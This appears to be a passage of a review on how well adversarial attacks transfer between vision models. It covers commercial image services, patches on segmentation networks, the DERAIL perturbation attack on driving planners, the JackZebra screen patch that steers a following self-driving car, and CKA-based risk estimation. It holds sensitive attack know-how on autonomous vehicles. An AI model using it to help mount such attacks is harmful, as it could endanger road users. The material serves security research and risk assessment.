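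Starting the surrogate from ImageNet weights had small and inconsistent effects. In object recognition, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. If pretraining had made the surrogate more similar to the target, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues conclude that "model similarity" is hard to define. Nobody outside the companies knows which weights the services started from, so the result does not contradict the evidence that shared pretraining helps an attacker.

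The choice of surrogate mattered little overall. In the regression for misclassification, the service accounted for about 65% of the variation and the algorithm for another 24%. Pretraining and changes to the surrogate's training data together added about 1%.

None of the nine algorithms uses momentum, random resizing or a feature-level loss, and each attack used a single surrogate. Newer attacks do far better in lab tests, so these rates probably understate what a well-informed attacker could achieve at the same budget. The services may also have changed since 2022.

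### Patches on segmentation models

An attacker who can't alter a camera's image directly may have to place a patch in the scene. A patch is a visible pattern that can contain any colours but changes nothing outside its borders.

In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) optimised a separate patch for each of six real-time convolutional segmentation networks and the transformer SegFormer. All seven models were trained on Cityscapes, so the test was intra-domain.

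Each patch measured 200 by 200 pixels, about 2% of a Cityscapes image, and had to work on any street scene. The researchers optimised each one on the Cityscapes training images, which they randomly rescaled, cropped and flipped before pasting the patch into the centre. The next table gives mIoU on the validation images. The last column gives each model's mIoU under the most damaging patch built on any of the other six.

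| Model | Random patch | Its own patch | Worst patch from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96 | 79.14 | 89.82 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19 | 73.16 | 86.13 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52 | 77.91 | 86.29 |
| ICNet | 65.55 | 62.04 | 65.38 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10 | 65.05 | 71.15 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44 | 29.91 | 68.44 |
| SegFormer | 81.18 | 44.91 | 80.97 |

The patches hardly transferred between models. The patch for BiSeNetV2 lowered that model's score by 38.5 points more than a random patch did, but it lowered every other model's score by less than 0.1 points more. Even the three PIDNets, which are different sizes of one design, were unaffected by one another's patches.

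This contrasts sharply with Park and colleagues' tests on Cityscapes, where perturbations covering the whole image severely degraded even convolutional networks with a different backbone. A patch covers much less of the image, and Shekhar and colleagues report that its effect on convolutional networks stays local. They also optimised each patch on one surrogate with a simple loss, without the refinements that help attacks transfer. The table therefore shows only that this patch attack doesn't transfer, and a patch optimised on several surrogates might do better. The researchers pasted all the patches in digitally, so the results don't cover the effects of printing, lighting or the camera.

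### Small perturbations against driving planners

An end-to-end planner uses one network to interpret camera images and plan the car's path, whereas a segmentation model only labels the road. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners in NAVSIM, a driving simulation built on recorded scenes. The planners were DiffusionDrive and three models from the GTRS family.

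All four planners use an encoder to turn the camera images into a map of features seen from above, then use these features to score a fixed set of candidate paths. The car follows the path with the highest score. The attack, DERAIL, perturbs the camera image so that an unsafe path scores highest. Its loss rewards planned paths that race forward, drift sideways or brake suddenly.

With full access to the planner and a perturbation budget of 8/255, DERAIL lowered the driving score by 40% to 80% and caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenes. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. It is set to zero if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the road.

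To test transfer, Bouzidi and colleagues built one perturbation on each planner, to be added to every frame, and applied it unchanged to the other three. The perturbation built on GTRS-DP lowered that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but lowered GTRS-Dense's score only from 0.86 to 0.78. The perturbation built on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.88 to 0.81. GTRS-Aug, which its developers had trained on altered images, lost about 0.03 when attacked with the perturbation from either GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense.

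Even within the family, the evidence for transfer comes from only a few collisions. The perturbation from GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%. All the collision rates in this test are multiples of 1/79, which suggests that the test had 79 scenes and that collisions rose from five to eight.

Bouzidi and colleagues report "near-zero" transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, but their results table covers only the GTRS family. They attribute the failed transfer to differences in backbone, image size and how the planners produce a path. All three differed at once, so the test cannot show which mattered most.

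### A patch that adjusts to its victim

The most successful transfer to a driving model comes from JackZebra, a very different kind of attack. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it and is by a different team from the one that extracted models from phone apps. The attacker drives in front of the victim's self-driving car and uses a screen on the rear of the attacking vehicle to try to lead the victim, without a crash, to a destination the attacker has chosen.

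The attacker prepares five patches in advance, each meant to make the victim steer at a particular angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. During the drive, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim. If the victim turns too little or starts to return to its own route, the system switches to a patch for a different angle. When the attacker had access to the victim's model, the victim reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes with both models tested.

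Sun and colleagues then tested transfer between versions of one driving model, TCP. They built the patches on one version and used them against two others on four routes. All three versions had a ResNet-34 backbone but differed in some later layers. The first target followed the attacker's route to the end every time. The second, which the researchers had fine-tuned further, completed 79%, 89%, 100% and 100% of the routes. After a change of patch, the first target steered in the intended direction 73% to 100% of the time, and the second did so 71% to 76% of the time.

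Transfer between the GTRS planners was weak, even though they share a backbone, preprocessing, and the module that builds the view from above. The evidence from the two driving studies is therefore not enough to conclude that a shared backbone makes an attack transfer. The attacks also differ in other ways.

| | DERAIL, within the GTRS family | JackZebra, between versions of TCP |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | A camera image, slightly | A screen in the scene, freely |
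| Similarity of surrogate and target | Same backbone, different ways of choosing a path | Same model in different versions |
| Feedback from the target | None | The victim's movements, throughout the drive |
| Measure | Fall in driving score | Share of the attacker's route completed |
| Result | 0.03 to 0.09 | 79% to 100% |

The DERAIL figures are for perturbations built on GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense.

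The most important difference between JackZebra and DERAIL may be that JackZebra uses feedback. If a transferred patch makes the victim car turn 10 degrees instead of 18, JackZebra can keep correcting until the car is back on the attacker's route, whereas DERAIL can't adjust its perturbation. JackZebra's attacker effectively queries the target by watching it, so JackZebra is not a pure transfer attack, even though the surrogate's weights differ from the target's.

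The leading car itself might also cause part of the effect. Sun and colleagues report no simulated route with a blank or random display, so their tests can't show how often the victim would have followed that car anyway.

A physical test compared steering with and without a patch, using two small robot cars indoors and a phone as the screen. Without a patch, the victim car steered almost straight, at an average of 1.4 degrees. In the same room, the patch for left turns made it steer an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the patch for right turns 13.1 degrees to the right. The patches therefore work through a real camera, at least at this scale, but the test did not examine transfer.

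### What the rest of the system changes

A deployed system does more than run a network on an image file. Each extra step can weaken an attack, though some have less effect than one might expect.

**Resizing.** DiffusionDrive receives images of 256 by 1,024 pixels and the GTRS planners receive images of 512 by 2,048, so the same perturbation appears differently in their inputs. Bouzidi and colleagues think this partly explains the poor transfer. They did not test resizing separately, but in a test by Gu and colleagues, resizing alone undid most of an attack on a segmentation network.

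**Noise and compression.** JPEG compression removes fine detail and camera noise adds some, so both can damage an attack's carefully calculated pattern. Bouzidi and colleagues smoothed the altered camera images or added random noise to them. The DERAIL attack lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 58% without either change, by 33% with smoothing and by 41% with noise. For the three GTRS planners, smoothing or noise changed the drop by at most about 8 percentage points, and sometimes made it larger. These perturbations were built on the attacked planner itself. Transferred perturbations start out weaker, so they might not survive as well.

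Weather can interfere with a physical patch. Sun and colleagues, who had access to the victim's model, tested JackZebra on one simulated route in 14 combinations of weather and light. The attack failed to lead the victim along the whole route in three of them. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of these cases, and in the third, the low sun reflected off the back of the attacker's vehicle and changed the patch's colours.

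A car's camera keeps taking pictures, so a perturbation that works on one frame may fail on the next. An attacker can use a single pattern for every frame, though this can weaken the attack. It reduced DERAIL's effect on the driving score from 58% to 42% for DiffusionDrive, but made no real difference for GTRS-DP (74% and 76%). Averaging over frames would therefore not necessarily remove the attack.

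**Other cameras and sensors.** DERAIL lowered scores by 47% to 74% when it altered the front camera's view and by 7% to 51% when it altered a side camera's view. A planner with several views can evidently compensate for some errors, but not reliably when the front view is wrong. The systems JackZebra attacked also had satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer, and still followed the attacker. Sun and colleagues suggest that a car should check its camera input against maps and its other sensors over a longer stretch of road. They also cite attacks that fool both a camera and a laser scanner at once, so adding a sensor is not a complete defence.

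An attack can greatly disturb a network's internal features without changing what the car does. Bouzidi and colleagues, with full access to the planner, tested an attack that disturbs the encoder's features as much as possible. It lowered the scores of the GTRS planners by 19% to 23% but left DiffusionDrive's score almost unchanged. Another attack, DERAIL, lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 60% at the same budget. Most cross-domain attacks, including BIA and GenSeg, work by disturbing features, so a large drop in mIoU is weak evidence that a car would crash.

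A small change in the scores can also switch the car to a completely different path, because these planners choose from a fixed set. None of the four planners checks the chosen path against separate safety rules. A car with such a check might reject a path that leads off the road.

The definition of success also matters more in a complete system. Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in the driving score as a success. By this standard, a patch of random colours succeeded 42% to 55% of the time, although it changed the average score by no more than 0.5%. The transferred perturbations that lowered GTRS-Aug's score by only 0.03 had a success rate of 100%.

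### Estimating the risk from a choice of surrogates

The owner of a deployed system who wants to measure its risk from transferred attacks has to choose which surrogate models to test with. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that nobody can test them all, because there are too many possible models, attacks and inputs. They propose using some surrogates that are similar to the target and some that are not, on the assumption that the two groups will expose different weaknesses.

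To measure similarity, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA). The owner feeds the same images to both networks. For each network, the owner then makes a table that shows, for every pair of images i and j, how similar the network's activations are. If K̃ and L̃ are the two tables after subtracting their averages, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{K}_{ij}\,\tilde{L}_{ij}}{\|\tilde{K}\| \, \|\tilde{L}\|}$$

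This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, and it lies between 0 and 1. It is high if the networks agree on which images resemble each other. The formula doesn't use labels, so the two networks can have different classes.

Cox and Bunzel suggest a CKA of at least about 0.55 for the similar surrogates and at most about 0.35 for the dissimilar ones. Most pairs of convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds select the two ends of the usual range. Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three surrogates, including at least one from each group, and five or more for better coverage.

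The owner then attacks the target from each surrogate and uses regression to estimate the risk. Cox and Bunzel don't specify the regression or report any experiments, but a simple version could be a straight-line fit. Suppose surrogates with CKA scores of 0.60, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.30 fool the target 50%, 44%, 22% and 16% of the time. A line fitted to these points predicts a success rate of 33% for a surrogate with a score of 0.45, about the median for convolutional networks.

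Such a prediction is useful only if similarity predicts transfer, and the evidence for this is uncertain. Cox and Bunzel rely on an earlier study by Klause and Bunzel (2025), *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, which compared many convolutional networks. It found that complex networks such as DenseNet were less similar to the others but more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. A target can therefore be easy to fool even with surrogates that don't resemble it, perhaps because its gradients are large. The suggested thresholds also come from convolutional networks and may not suit transformers.

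Calculating the CKA score requires the target's activations, so the owner can do it but an outsider can't. Even without a regression, the owner would learn something by comparing attacks from similar and dissimilar surrogates. If only the similar surrogates succeed, the owner's safety depends on whether attackers can find or guess a related model. If the dissimilar ones succeed too, keeping the architecture secret offers little protection. If all of them fail, the owner knows only that these attacks failed at this budget, since a different surrogate or a better attack might still work.
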